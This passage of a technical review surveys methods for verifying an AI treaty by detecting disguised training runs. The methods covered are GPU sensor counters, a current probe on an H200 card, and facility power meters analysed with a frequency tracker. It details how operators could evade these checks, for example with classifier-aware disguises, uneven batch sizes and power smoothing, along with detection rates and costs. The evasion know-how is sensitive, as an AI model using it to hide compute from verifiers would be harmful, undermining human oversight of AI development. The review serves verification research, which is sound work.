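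| Round and class of disguise | Classifier trained on ordinary work only | Classifier from the previous round | Retrained classifier, with this disguise held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing how heavily the job uses the chip | 6–96% | Same classifier | 59–100% |
| 2. Using less memory, or imitating other kinds of work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3. Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
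| 4. Combined disguises on one chip | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4. Disguises spread over several chips | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5. Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The column for ordinary work shows that a classifier unprepared for disguised jobs is unreliable. It was about 98 percent accurate on honest jobs but failed to detect one of the round 2 disguises at all.

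The column for the previous round's classifier comes closest to a real first encounter, in which an operator tries a new evasion method and the verifier hasn't yet responded. The worst result improved from 6 percent in round 1 to 20, 48 and 71 percent in the next three rounds. It fell back to 6 percent in round 5, when the evader could inspect the classifier and design the work to exploit its weaknesses.

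The held-out figures are higher, partly because they come from an easier test. The retrained classifier had seen other disguises from the same round, some of them closely related to the one held out. In rounds 3 and 5, Rahman and Tajdari also designed new features in response to that round's disguises, so the features drew on what they had learned from the held-out disguise even though its recordings were left out of the training data.

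One feature added in round 3 was cumulative energy. Over a fixed-length window, cumulative energy is average power multiplied by time, so it contains the same information as the absolute power levels that the forest classifying workloads as training or inference is supposed to do without.

### The average disguise and the best one

In the held-out test, the mean detection rate was 95.2 percent across the 18 families of disguise that required no knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2 percent with the two families from round 5 included. When Gargiulo and Kulp compare their own results with this earlier study, they misreport the mean across all twenty families as 98.2 percent, which is the pooled accuracy of a classifier that had seen the disguises. The mistake makes the share of disguised training that escaped detection look about four times smaller than it was. Kimpson correctly reports the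 results as 98 percent overall, falling to 43 percent in the worst case.

Even the correct mean overstates how well the classifier would detect an evader, who would choose the best disguise available rather than one at random. Detection was below 90 percent for five of the twenty families. One of these, from the first round, involved only how heavily the job used the chip, and it got past the classifier 41 percent of the time without any inside knowledge. The lowest detection rate was 42.6 percent, for a form of LoRA mixed with inference and tuned against the classifier. The rate for the comparable disguise of full training was 87.4 percent. This difference matters for a rule against large new models, because developers mainly use LoRA to adapt models that they have already trained.

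Rahman and Tajdari call round 5 a "disaster scenario for governance", equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. That description seems fair for a cloud provider watching its customers. But in a treaty between rival states, each side would want to inspect the classifier before accepting its results, since the other side might have rigged it. Rahman and Tajdari have also released their classifier and invited others to defeat it. Under a treaty, evaders may therefore usually know the classifier, and 42.6 and 87.4 percent may be the more relevant figures.

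Disguising a training job leaves less of the chip's capacity for training, and Rahman and Tajdari think the loss would be prohibitive for the largest training runs. In the most heavily padded jobs, the chip was idle 95 percent of the time, so training would take about twenty times as long. In the most diluted jobs, the chip ran twenty batches of inference for every batch of training. If the batches are the same size, only about an eighth of the arithmetic goes into training.

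How prohibitive this penalty is depends on the rule. With a twentyfold penalty, an evader would need about 20,000 H100s instead of 1,000 to reach the proposed treaty limit in a month. A company trying to make money probably wouldn't accept that, just as Gangwal and colleagues assumed a cryptocurrency miner wouldn't, but a government that already had the chips might. Rahman and Tajdari also leave open how much performance an evader would lose by using the most effective disguise, which requires knowing the classifier.

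### Training on several chips

In the held-out test, the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of the training in each of the four families of multi-chip disguise. This is the most encouraging result for a verifier, because any run near the treaty limit would need several chips. The mean detection rate was 93.8 percent across the 14 families of single-chip disguise that required no knowledge of the classifier.

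Rahman and Tajdari think training on several chips is easier to detect because the chips must exchange data in distinctive patterns. They write that the classifier learned to recognize the traffic over NVLink, but none of the nine counters measures that traffic. At most, the classifier picked up side effects, such as changes in power or memory activity while the chips communicated. That is plausible, given how much synchronized chips pause together, but the explanation is still a guess. A monitor that recorded NVLink traffic could test it.

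The four families were also closely related, and all ran on single servers. A classifier that had seen three of them therefore found little new in the fourth. The previous round's classifier, which had seen none of them, caught between 71 and 100 percent. None of the multi-chip disguises used knowledge of the classifier, so nobody knows whether an evader with that knowledge could hide a multi-chip run as well as a single-chip one.

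### Limits of the experiment

Rahman and Tajdari tested no cluster of servers, and no job used more than eight GPUs. They expect larger runs to be at least as distinctive because those runs need so much communication, but the links between servers differ from those within a server. All the chips tested were made by NVIDIA and dated from 2020 or later. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also make AI chips with their own sensors, and a classifier for those would need new recordings and perhaps different features.

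The choice of permitted work is probably a bigger problem. The collection had only 40 inference programs and fewer than 20 programs unrelated to machine learning, and 34 of the 185 runs in that last group were of idle chips. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they included no inference service with many simultaneous users, which is what an operator with thousands of chips would most often declare. The collection also had no data processing or predictive analytics. A more realistic mix could raise or lower the 3.06 percent false-positive rate considerably, and even a small rise would mean many more false alarms across a large fleet.

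Rahman and Tajdari tested only disguises that used PyTorch, a standard machine learning framework. An expert who wrote custom kernels could control the chip's activity in finer detail, but they did not test this. They also took readings only about once a second, so it is unclear whether faster sampling would make such an expert easier to catch.

In all these tests, the classifier received the counters' true values. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timing and memory measurements for cases where a verifier can't trust those values. Rahman describes a follow-up project in *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, posted on Manifund, a site where researchers seek funding. Rahman writes that weaknesses in NVIDIA's software, and in any operating system that runs beside the job, could let an evader substitute false readings. The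 project will therefore surround six RTX 3090 cards with external sensors, including a thermal camera, microphones and a current probe.

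## What does a current probe outside the chip add?

A sensor clamped around a power cable works without the chip's software, so the operator can't change its readings by changing the driver or monitoring program. Gargiulo and Kulp tested how much a verifier could learn from such a sensor. They used one H200 NVL, the version of NVIDIA's H200 that plugs into an ordinary server as a card.

### How the probe works

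The sensor is a Rogowski coil, a long, thin coil of wire on a flexible core that loops around the cable. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too, which induces a voltage in the coil. The voltage equals *M* × d*I*/d*t*, where d*I*/d*t* is the rate at which the current changes and *M* is a constant that depends on the coil's size and number of turns. An integrator circuit adds up this voltage over time to recover the rises and falls in the current. With this probe, a sudden rise of 10 amperes, or 120 watts at the cable's 12 volts, produces half a volt.

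The coil doesn't touch the metal of the wires or interrupt the circuit. It has to enclose only the wires that bring current to the card, because the field from the return wires would cancel theirs.

A steady current creates a steady magnetic field, which induces no voltage in the probe. If the card's power drops and stays down, the probe registers the drop, but its reading returns to zero within a few hundredths of a second. After that, the probe picks up only the ripple, the rapid fluctuation on top of the steady current. The deep drop that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded during the optimizer update is therefore mainly a drop in ripple, and the chip's average power may change much less. That would help explain why NVML readings from an A100 in training varied by only a few watts.

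The probe also misses the power the card draws through its server slot. A slot can supply up to 75 watts, according to *PowerSensor3*, and NVIDIA rates the H200 NVL at up to 600 watts, so as much as an eighth of the card's power could bypass the cable. Yang and colleagues measured most of the slot power by fitting an adapter between the card and the slot that diverts the power lines through a meter. The *PowerSensor3* meter works with a similar adapter. Its sensors respond to the magnetic field itself rather than to changes in it, so they can measure steady current. The meter also measures voltage, so it can report actual power, which it does 20,000 times a second. Its parts cost less than €100. But an installer has to open the server and route the card's whole supply through the device, which is much more intrusive than closing a loop around a cable.

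### Recognizing jobs from their power draw

Supercomputer operators had a use for power signatures before anyone proposed them for AI rules. In 2014, researchers misused a US National Science Foundation supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, looked for a way to spot such abuse without slowing the machines. They put one sensor on the power supply to a 36-server rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, recorded the current 120 times a second, and ran twelve scientific benchmark programs 50 times each. Two finished too quickly to analyze.

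A random forest identified three of the other ten programs perfectly. It did badly on programs that drew a nearly constant current, and recognized one of them only 3 percent of the time. For a sorting program it had perfect recall but only 17 percent precision, because it mistook many other programs for that one. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. The sorting program's F1 score was about 0.3, while six of the ten programs scored above 0.85.

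Copos and Peisert added recordings together to imitate a rack that runs several jobs at once. Average accuracy fell, but they could still identify one of the heaviest programs among ten others with about 93 percent precision and recall.

In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (2021), Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues tried to identify programs from the power a single IBM server drew at the wall socket, measured 200 times a second. They wanted to schedule jobs to suit a fluctuating electricity supply. Their macro-F1 score, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, was 98 percent for six benchmark programs that always ran with the same settings and 85 percent for a second version of the programs, run with varying numbers of threads. Accuracy improved when they treated each thread count as a separate class, so an ordinary change of settings seems to have altered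 the power signature.

In both experiments, the classifier had learned from other runs of the same programs, nobody was trying to hide anything, and the programs ran only on ordinary processors. A verifier's job is easier in that it doesn't need to name the program, but it does need to recognize the training of models that nobody has recorded before.

### Training, inference and other work on one H200

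Gargiulo and Kulp used seventeen open-weight language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. They recorded each model ten times during each of four activities: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA and fine-tuning with gradient accumulation. They also made ten recordings of each of 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip. That gave 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long with about 10 million samples per second. Another 680 recordings contained disguised training.

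The inference recordings made the test fairly hard because they were all prefill, with the same batch size as each model's training recordings. They differed from training only in having no backward pass or update. The other work was probably easier to recognize because it was mostly single operations in a loop, such as sorting numbers or copying memory, rather than complete scientific programs.

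The detector was a two-stage random forest like the one Rahman and Tajdari built. Of its 30 features, 22 describe how the signal divides among slow and fast fluctuations, and eight describe how its strength rises and falls over time. None depends on the overall size of the signal.

On models absent from its training data, the forest was 97 percent accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.955. Macro-F1 is useful here because 55 percent of the recordings were of training. A detector that labeled every recording as training would be 55 percent accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.24.

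Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that the optimizer update, which appears as a short lull in the ripple, does the most to make training recognizable. They made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update, and for three models they shortened the accumulation cycle to make it fit. A job whose steps last longer than five seconds would produce some windows without an update, and they didn't test the detector on such windows.

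### Four classes of disguise

The 680 disguised recordings cover four classes of evasion, each applied to all seventeen models. "Hardened" forests were also trained on disguised recordings. The detection ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals for the average over the models, so the rate for a single model could lie outside them. The last column gives the range of overhead, compared with full fine-tuning of the same model, for the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp list it.

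| Class of disguise | Forest trained on ordinary work only | Hardened forest, this class held out | Hardened forest, this model held out | Training throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the job down | 74–92% | 100% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% | 34–69% |
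| The same, with an added rule for the dip | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 34–69% |

The hardened forest handled new models better than new disguises. LoRA mixed with inference was the hardest to detect because its update takes up only about 50 milliseconds of the five-second recording, or 1 percent. The forest's features summarize the whole recording, so such a short event barely changes them.

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the single deepest dip. They first calculate the strength of the ripple in half-millisecond steps, and then

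depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median over the recording).

The depth of a dip ranges from 0 for a flat signal to 1 for complete silence. It was typically 0.68 for the disguised LoRA jobs. The rule changes a verdict from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold and more than half of the signal during the dip lies below 10,000 cycles per second. The second condition excludes moments when the chip is idle, because high-frequency noise dominates the signal then.

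They set the threshold just high enough that none of the ordinary inference or non-AI recordings used for calibration triggered the rule. On recordings left out of the calibration, the rule raised the false-positive rate by 0.6 percentage points for the forest trained on ordinary work and by 2.5 for the hardened forest tested on a new disguise. With five-second windows, an increase of 2.5 points would add a false alarm about every three minutes on each chip, so a verifier would have to look for repeated flags before acting.

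The 98 percent figure also comes from an easier test than the 48 to 88 percent. The hardened forest had no examples of this disguise, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to catch it, and they didn't test a disguise aimed at the rule. They describe their four classes as a first look at evasion and not a comprehensive test.

An evader could probably tolerate the slowdown from any of these disguises. Losing 28 to 69 percent of throughput makes a run take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long, compared with twenty times for the most heavily padded jobs that Rahman and Tajdari tried. The check therefore has to detect disguised runs rather than rely on the slowdown to deter them. For LoRA, the slowdown is larger than the table suggests, because undisguised LoRA is usually much faster than full fine-tuning.

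### How fast the probe has to sample

The detector needed far fewer than ten million samples a second. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy fell from 96.6 to 94.6 percent and macro-F1 from 0.955 to 0.928. Some of that drop may be chance, since accuracy was even lower, at 92.1 percent, when they kept twice as many samples.

Capturing a fluctuation takes at least two samples per cycle, so 38,000 samples a second can capture fluctuations of up to 19,000 cycles per second. Almost all of the signal is in that range. About 0.4 percent of it was above 20,000 cycles per second during inference and the forward and backward passes, and 1.5 percent during the update. Kimpson, who used the same model of probe on another H200 NVL setup at the same hosting company, found that 99.3 percent of the variation in a training signal was below 20,000 cycles per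 second. Capacitors on the card probably smooth out most of the faster fluctuations before they reach the cable.

Slower sampling makes continuous monitoring much more practical. At two bytes per sample, the full rate would produce about 1.7 terabytes per chip per day, and the slowest rate tested would produce about 7 gigabytes. An even slower instrument might be enough, because the phases of a training step differ most at frequencies below 200 cycles per second, but Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test one.

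### New recordings and different hardware

Kimpson also used the published recordings to check the result. A similar forest, with 25 features and 200,000 samples per second, reached a macro-F1 of 0.891 and an accuracy of 91 percent. The lower sampling rate explains only part of the shortfall, since the original forest scored between 0.93 and 0.95 at comparable rates.

Kimpson also trained forests on the published data and tested them on new recordings of jobs that used a much smaller language model, with 168 million parameters. The forest trained on ordinary work flagged all the undisguised training as training, along with 2.4 percent of prefill and no decode. But it completely missed one of three runs in which training and inference shared the chip. The hardened forest caught all three, but it also flagged every window of honest prefill as training. Differences in equipment and model size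 may account for some of this. Even so, hardening a detector can evidently make it useless for a common kind of permitted work, and this problem doesn't show up in its detection rates on disguised jobs. One alternative is to compare each chip's readings with recordings of its own declared work.

Nobody has tested a detector of this kind on a second model of accelerator. *HAWC-Leak* (Chowdhury, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a single circuit board with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The "heterogeneous architecture" in the paper's full title refers to different circuits on that one chip. The team ran three cryptographic algorithms and a tiny image-processing network on it, one at a time, and also recorded the board at idle. Their random forest classifier identified all five classes with 100 percent accuracy on about 100 test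 recordings of each.

Chowdhury and colleagues warn that their perfect score may reflect overfitting to one controlled setup. They also started each active recording when the circuit began work and chose its length to suit the algorithm, so the forest may partly have learned these recording settings. A verifier couldn't time recordings this way. The experiment adds to the evidence that different computations leave different power traces, but it doesn't show that a detector trained on one chip would work on another. The best evidence for that is still the transfer between nine GPU models that Rahman and Tajdari found with on-chip counters. That result may not carry over to a probe, because each card's own power circuitry shapes the ripple.

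### The probe compared with the counters

To disguise a workload from the probe through software, an operator has to change how much current the card draws, which reduces throughput. Gargiulo and Kulp write that the probe would also need protection against tampering and probably continuous monitoring on site.

The probe's finer timing helps with brief events, such as a 50-millisecond update, which an H100's own power reading could miss altogether because it covers only a quarter of the running time. Gargiulo and Kulp think the higher sampling rate also makes evasion substantially harder, and they compare their 48 to 88 percent with the 42.6 percent that Rahman and Tajdari reported for a similar disguise. But the evader in Rahman and Tajdari's test had tuned the disguise against a known classifier, and no one has tried that against the probe. On ordinary work, the counters did about as well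 as the probe, even with five-second windows.

In exchange, the verifier gives up eight of the nine counters and keeps only part of the ninth. The probe doesn't show how much memory a job has allocated or how much data crosses the PCIe link, and it doesn't help with compute accounting, which needs the steady current. Detailed power and magnetic signals can also expose secrets about the model.

Each card needs its own probe, and someone has to reach the card to fit it. NVIDIA also sells the H200 as an SXM module for the larger servers that operators usually buy for big training runs. These modules draw power through a shared circuit board, so they have no individual cables to clamp a probe around.

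## Can one meter on a whole facility detect training?

A meter on a building's power supply can cover thousands of chips without access to any of them. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether such a meter could detect a large training run at a facility that had declared inference. It usually could, but all the power readings were simulated. For training, they used Ko and Zhu's model, which was built to study the electricity grid, and added slow changes in the training rhythm. They wrote the inference part of the simulation themselves.

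Ko and Zhu based their numbers on published measurements, and the resulting power profiles roughly matched public traces and the experience of data-center engineers. Measurements of whole facilities are proprietary, so Ko and Zhu couldn't compare their profiles with them numerically.

### The simulated facility

One job takes 90 percent of the simulated facility's peak computing power, while four small training jobs and four small fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The main job is either inference, as declared, or a hidden training run. The small jobs run in both cases, so the detector can't identify the hidden run by flagging any sign of training.

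The hidden training run completes 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second. The inference load combines irregular fluctuation from decode, a slow swell as the mix of requests changes, and short pulses from prefill. The study's most important assumption is that none of these has a regular rhythm, because the detector works by looking for one. The Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), a briefing for the data-center industry, gives this assumption some support. It describes repeated facility-wide fluctuations during training and no similar pattern during inference.

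The simulation makes detection harder than it might be by treating all the inference as a single service. A real facility would run many independent copies, whose fluctuations would mostly cancel out.

### A line that wanders

A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's fluctuation occurs at each frequency. If a facility's power drops once a second, its spectrum has tall, narrow peaks, called lines, at one cycle per second (1 Hz) and at multiples of that frequency. Irregular fluctuation spreads over many frequencies and produces no line. The main line in a training facility's spectrum is at the iteration cadence, the rate at which the job repeats its steps.

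The cadence of a real run changes over time. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so one overheated GPU or congested network link delays the whole job. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which such faults cut training speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. If the cadence drifts from 1 Hz to 0.9 Hz during a recording, the line spreads over that range in a spectrum of the whole recording, and its peak drops toward the background.

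### How the tracker works

Kimpson and colleagues address this with Viterbi tracking, a method borrowed from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves. It follows a line as it moves, and they apply it to five minutes of readings at a time.

The program first subtracts the average power and cuts the recording into 16-second frames. Each frame overlaps the next by half, so five minutes contain 36 of them. It then computes a spectrum for each frame. A 16-second frame can distinguish frequencies about 1/16 Hz apart, which divides the search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz into 23 bins.

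Next, the program scores every bin by its contrast, the natural logarithm of the bin's power divided by the median power of all bins in that frame. A bin with median power scores 0, and a bin with ten times that power scores 2.3. Because each bin is compared only with bins in the same frame, a general rise in the facility's power doesn't look like a line.

Finally, the program looks for the best path through the frames, taking one bin from each. The score of that path is

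*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − λ Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ].

*N* is the number of frames, and *j* is the frame number. *k*ⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame *j*, and *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) is the contrast of that bin. The first sum adds up the contrast along the path. The second adds up how many bins the path moves from each frame to the next, and λ is the penalty per bin, which is 1 throughout the study. "Max" means the program takes the path with the highest total. The program avoids trying all 23³⁶ possible paths by working through the frames in order and keeping only the best path to each bin.

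If a training line has eight times the median power in every frame, its contrast is about 2.1, and *V* is also 2.1 if the line never moves. If it moves by one bin in every second frame, the penalty averages about 0.5 and *V* is 1.6. Inference also has a best path, because some bin is always the highest, but the high bins are scattered across the range and the penalties for jumping between them cancel most of the gain. The paper's inference example scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 for declaring training.

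### Detection without a disguise

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold to allow a 1 percent false-alarm rate, which in most of their tests meant that 2 of 200 simulated inference windows exceeded it. The exact threshold is therefore a little uncertain.

The tracker detected every training window when the cadence was steady or drifted moderately, and 96 percent at the largest drift tested. A test that looks for a sharp peak at one fixed frequency detected 98 percent on a steady cadence, 59 percent with a typical drift of 0.1 Hz, and only 23 percent with a drift of 0.4 Hz. A benchmark detector that knew the average spectra of both kinds of facility, which no real verifier would, detected every window, so the tracker was never more than 4 percentage points below it.

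Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA published power readings from a large training job on H100s in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). Most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, and they write that a GPU's power can fall close to its idle level while the chips communicate. The 30 percent drop in the simulation may therefore be too cautious, and a deeper drop would be easier to detect.

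The simulated cadence may be too fast for the largest runs, though. The drops can be tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job, according to Choukse and colleagues. Suppose 16,000 H100s train a model with 400 billion parameters on 16 million tokens per step. Each step takes 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about six seconds at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip. The resulting cadence of 0.17 Hz is well below the range the tracker searches.

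A verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames and windows. That would delay each verdict, which hardly matters for a run that lasts weeks. But nobody has tested how well it works, and such a slow rhythm might be harder to distinguish from ordinary variation in a facility's load over tens of seconds.

### The slowest meter that would work

Kimpson and colleagues also tried slower meters. Detection stayed near 100 percent with 20, 10, 5 or 2 readings per second. It fell to 33 percent with one reading per second, and the tracker was useless with one every two seconds.

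Each reading also has to average power over a short time. For example, a job might run at full power for 0.7 seconds and at 70 percent for 0.3 seconds, repeating every second. Any one-second window contains 0.7 seconds of high power and 0.3 seconds of low power, wherever it starts, so the average is always 91 percent and the readings don't show the rhythm. Half-second averages still range from 82 to 100 percent, depending on where they start.

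Averaging over τ seconds multiplies a fluctuation of frequency *f* by |sin(π*f*τ) / (π*f*τ)|. For a 1 Hz fluctuation, this factor is 0.64 when τ is half a second and zero when τ is one second. In the simulation, the detection rate was 94 percent with half-second averages and 32 percent with one-second averages, even at 20 readings per second.

Two readings per second is enough only because the simulated meter doesn't filter out fast fluctuations before sampling. Sampling at that rate can't properly represent anything faster than 1 Hz, so a 1.3 Hz cadence shows up as a false line at 0.7 Hz, which the tracker detects just as well. Many instruments filter before sampling to prevent such errors, and a meter that did so would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole search range.

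These are modest requirements, but a facility's existing readings may not meet them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes a Meta cluster where each rack's power supply reports a one-second running average, which the monitoring system logs every few seconds. These readings also overstate the true power. NVIDIA's usual on-chip power reading is a one-second average too. A verifier would therefore probably need its own meter even if it trusted the operator's readings.

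### What it costs to hide the rhythm

An operator who knows about the tracker can try to disrupt the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight strategies at 46 settings in total, and the tracker caught at least 95 percent of windows in 43 of them. The table shows the largest share of windows that each broad class of strategy hid, and includes a stronger form of one strategy that the researchers tested separately. The overhead figures are for the settings that hid the most, and come from running the strategies on one A100.

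| Class of disguise | Hidden from fixed-frequency tests | Hidden from the tracker | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pauses between steps | 88% | 24% | 159% more time |
| A deliberately drifting cadence | 71% | 3% or less | 356% more time |
| Uneven amounts of work per step | 88% | 55% | No extra time, 267% more compute |
| The same, in a stronger form | not reported | 73% | No extra time per token, 93% more compute |
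| Shifting the rhythm, reshaping the dips, or mixing in other jobs | A large share in most cases | 0% | Mostly not measured |

Uneven work is the only class that hid most windows from the tracker. It keeps the chips busy, so they process as many tokens per second as before, but the model learns less from each token. The reason is that training on a bigger batch of data gives a more accurate update, with diminishing returns. A standard approximation for the progress made in one step is

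*h*(*B*) = *B* / (*B* + *B*₀),

where *B* is the batch size and *B*₀ depends on how much the examples disagree about the best update. If *B*₀ is 14 units of data, a step on 80 units makes only 2.3 times as much progress as a step on 8 units, for ten times the computation. A schedule with very uneven batches spends much of its computation on those inefficient large steps.

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much extra compute disguising a training run takes by training a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. With the strongest disguise, they needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result, or 81 percent more after adjusting the training settings to suit it. A training run at the treaty limit used earlier would then take 1,000 H100s about two months instead of one.

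The penalty could be smaller for a large model. If *B*₀ is much larger than every batch, *h*(*B*) is nearly proportional to *B*, and uneven batches waste very little. No one has measured the penalty near the scale the treaty would cover.

The perfect scores in the last row should also be interpreted with care. When the simulated operator gave the hidden run a smaller share of the facility, the rest went to the small training and fine-tuning jobs, which have rhythms of their own. So that test doesn't show whether the tracker could find a small run behind a large amount of inference. The test of reshaped dips has a similar problem. At one end of its range, the dips were filled completely, which left the main run with no rhythm to detect. If the tracker flagged those windows too, it was probably following the small background jobs, which stand out more once the irregular inference is gone.

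### Adding up the evidence over a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate would give even an honest operator about three false alarms a day. A disguised training run may go undetected in most windows and still trigger more alarms than inference would. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows with a test that works like a series of fair bets.

The verifier starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the facility is training. After each window, it computes *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated inference windows that scored at least as high, and multiplies the stake by 1 / (2√*p*). A *p* of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, a *p* of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a *p* near 1 cuts it nearly in half.

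If the facility is running inference, all values of *p* are equally likely and the multiplier averages 1. The bet is fair, so the stake has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, the level at which the verifier raises an alarm. This limit holds however long the verifier watches, provided that the windows are independent. Two windows that outscored all 5,000 examples would be enough to trigger the alarm, since each would multiply the stake by about 35. An undisguised training run could therefore trigger it within ten minutes.

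Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 runs of one day each with the strongest disguise. The test caught 44 percent of them within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. It caught the weaker form of this disguise in every run within six hours. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest operation.

In 25 of the 26 runs that went undetected (the remaining 13 percent), the stake had no tendency to grow, so this test would probably never flag them, however long it ran. Detection depended on the cadence. Slower runs were easy to detect despite the disguise, but runs in a band covering about 40 percent of the simulated cadences triggered the tracker in only 1 to 7 percent of windows. If all the undetected runs were in that band, the test missed about a third of the runs there.

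The simulation assigned the cadences at random, but a real operator could choose one more likely to escape detection, so the 87 percent is too optimistic for an operator who has studied the tracker. A better detector might recover some of the loss. Kimpson and colleagues tried one that adds up the evidence from all possible paths instead of using only the best, which raised detection of the strongest disguise from 28 to 36 percent of windows.

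### Power smoothing

Operators also smooth their power draw to protect the grid. Choukse and colleagues explain that large, regular power swings can make power-station turbine shafts vibrate and cause oscillations along transmission lines. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused such an oscillation by varying its output by about 200 megawatts, and a large training job could cause bigger swings. Electric utilities may therefore limit how fast a customer's load changes and how much it fluctuates at particular frequencies. One typical range is 0.1 to 20 Hz, which includes the tracker's whole search range.

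Giving the chips extra work during the dips can smooth the load. Choukse and colleagues built a program that does this and slows training by less than 5 percent. The similar program on Meta's cluster, which removed the training pulses completely, slows it by less than 3 percent. Newer NVIDIA chips can also hold their power above a set minimum. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 percent of the chip's rated power, this used 10.5 percent more energy. Power could still swing by up to 20 percent of the rated level, because the chip can briefly exceed its rating, so a rhythm might remain.

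Smoothing therefore carries a far smaller penalty than the 93 percent for uneven work. An operator that already has an ordinary engineering reason to smooth its load could hide the rhythm with almost no additional penalty.

Energy storage wastes less electricity. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a rack whose power supplies contain capacitors, components that quickly store electricity when the rack's demand dips and release it when demand peaks. When NVIDIA trained a language model on a rack with these supplies, peak demand from the grid fell by 30 percent and the fluctuations in the incoming power largely disappeared.

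The capacitors hold 65 joules per GPU. If a training step is 70 percent computation and 30 percent communication, flattening the load requires storing 0.21 joules per watt of swing for each second the step lasts. With one-second steps, 65 joules can therefore flatten a swing of at most about 310 watts per GPU. With six-second steps, the limit is about 50 watts, so the power swings from slow steps would still show up at the meter. That may soon change, because NVIDIA advertises 20 times more energy storage in its Vera Rubin racks. Some operators install much larger batteries for the whole site, as xAI did at its Colossus data center, according to *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025).

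Smoothing can be incomplete or temporary. The smoothing features built into some newer NVIDIA racks have a service life of one to two years, depending on use, according to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*. For large batteries, *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes the control needed for good smoothing as an open challenge. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, removing half of the fluctuation around the cadence lowered detection by no more than 2 percentage points, while removing at least 90 percent near the middle of the range cut detection to between 45 and 63 percent. They didn't simulate storage that flattens the load entirely.

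### Where the meter would have to go

If a battery smooths a facility's power draw, a verifier can still recover the training rhythm by metering between the battery and the accelerators, where the power has not yet been smoothed. It can also meter the battery itself. To keep the facility's load flat, the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training, so its current varies at the same frequency.

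| Where the smoothing happens | Where a meter could still record the rhythm |
|---|---|
| Battery for the whole site | Between the battery and the racks, or on the battery |
| Capacitors in each rack's power supply | Inside the rack, between the power supply and the servers |
| Extra work or a minimum power level on the chip | Possibly nowhere, because the chip's own power is smooth |

Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage, partly because equipment farther from the chips then doesn't have to withstand the swings. But storage there makes verification harder, because one meter can no longer cover a building and each rack needs its own instrument at a point that the operator's technicians regularly handle.

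Moving the meter doesn't help if the chips do extra work to fill the dips in power. A current probe or the on-chip counters might still register a difference between real training and this filler work, for example in memory traffic, but nobody has tried to detect training while the filler is running. The smoothing equipment is also weak evidence of training, because a facility that only serves customers needs it less but may still have it as part of a standard rack.

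Even without smoothing, the tracker responds to ordinary loads with a similar rhythm. It also can't measure how much computation a line in the spectrum represents, so it can't distinguish small training runs that a treaty may permit from larger ones.

### What a utility can see

Power companies already meter every large customer, but usually much too slowly for the tracker. Choukse and colleagues write that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, which contain hundreds of one-second steps. Grid operators have faster instruments for investigating disturbances. Ko and Zhu cite reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz, so at least some training rhythms have reached the grid.

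Ordinary utility records are more useful for finding undeclared facilities than for checking declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the pattern to look for as a high, flat load that barely changes between day and night. How well this works depends on size:

| Number of H100s or equivalent | Continuous load | Customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Other data centers, cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters, paper mills, large hospitals |
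| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

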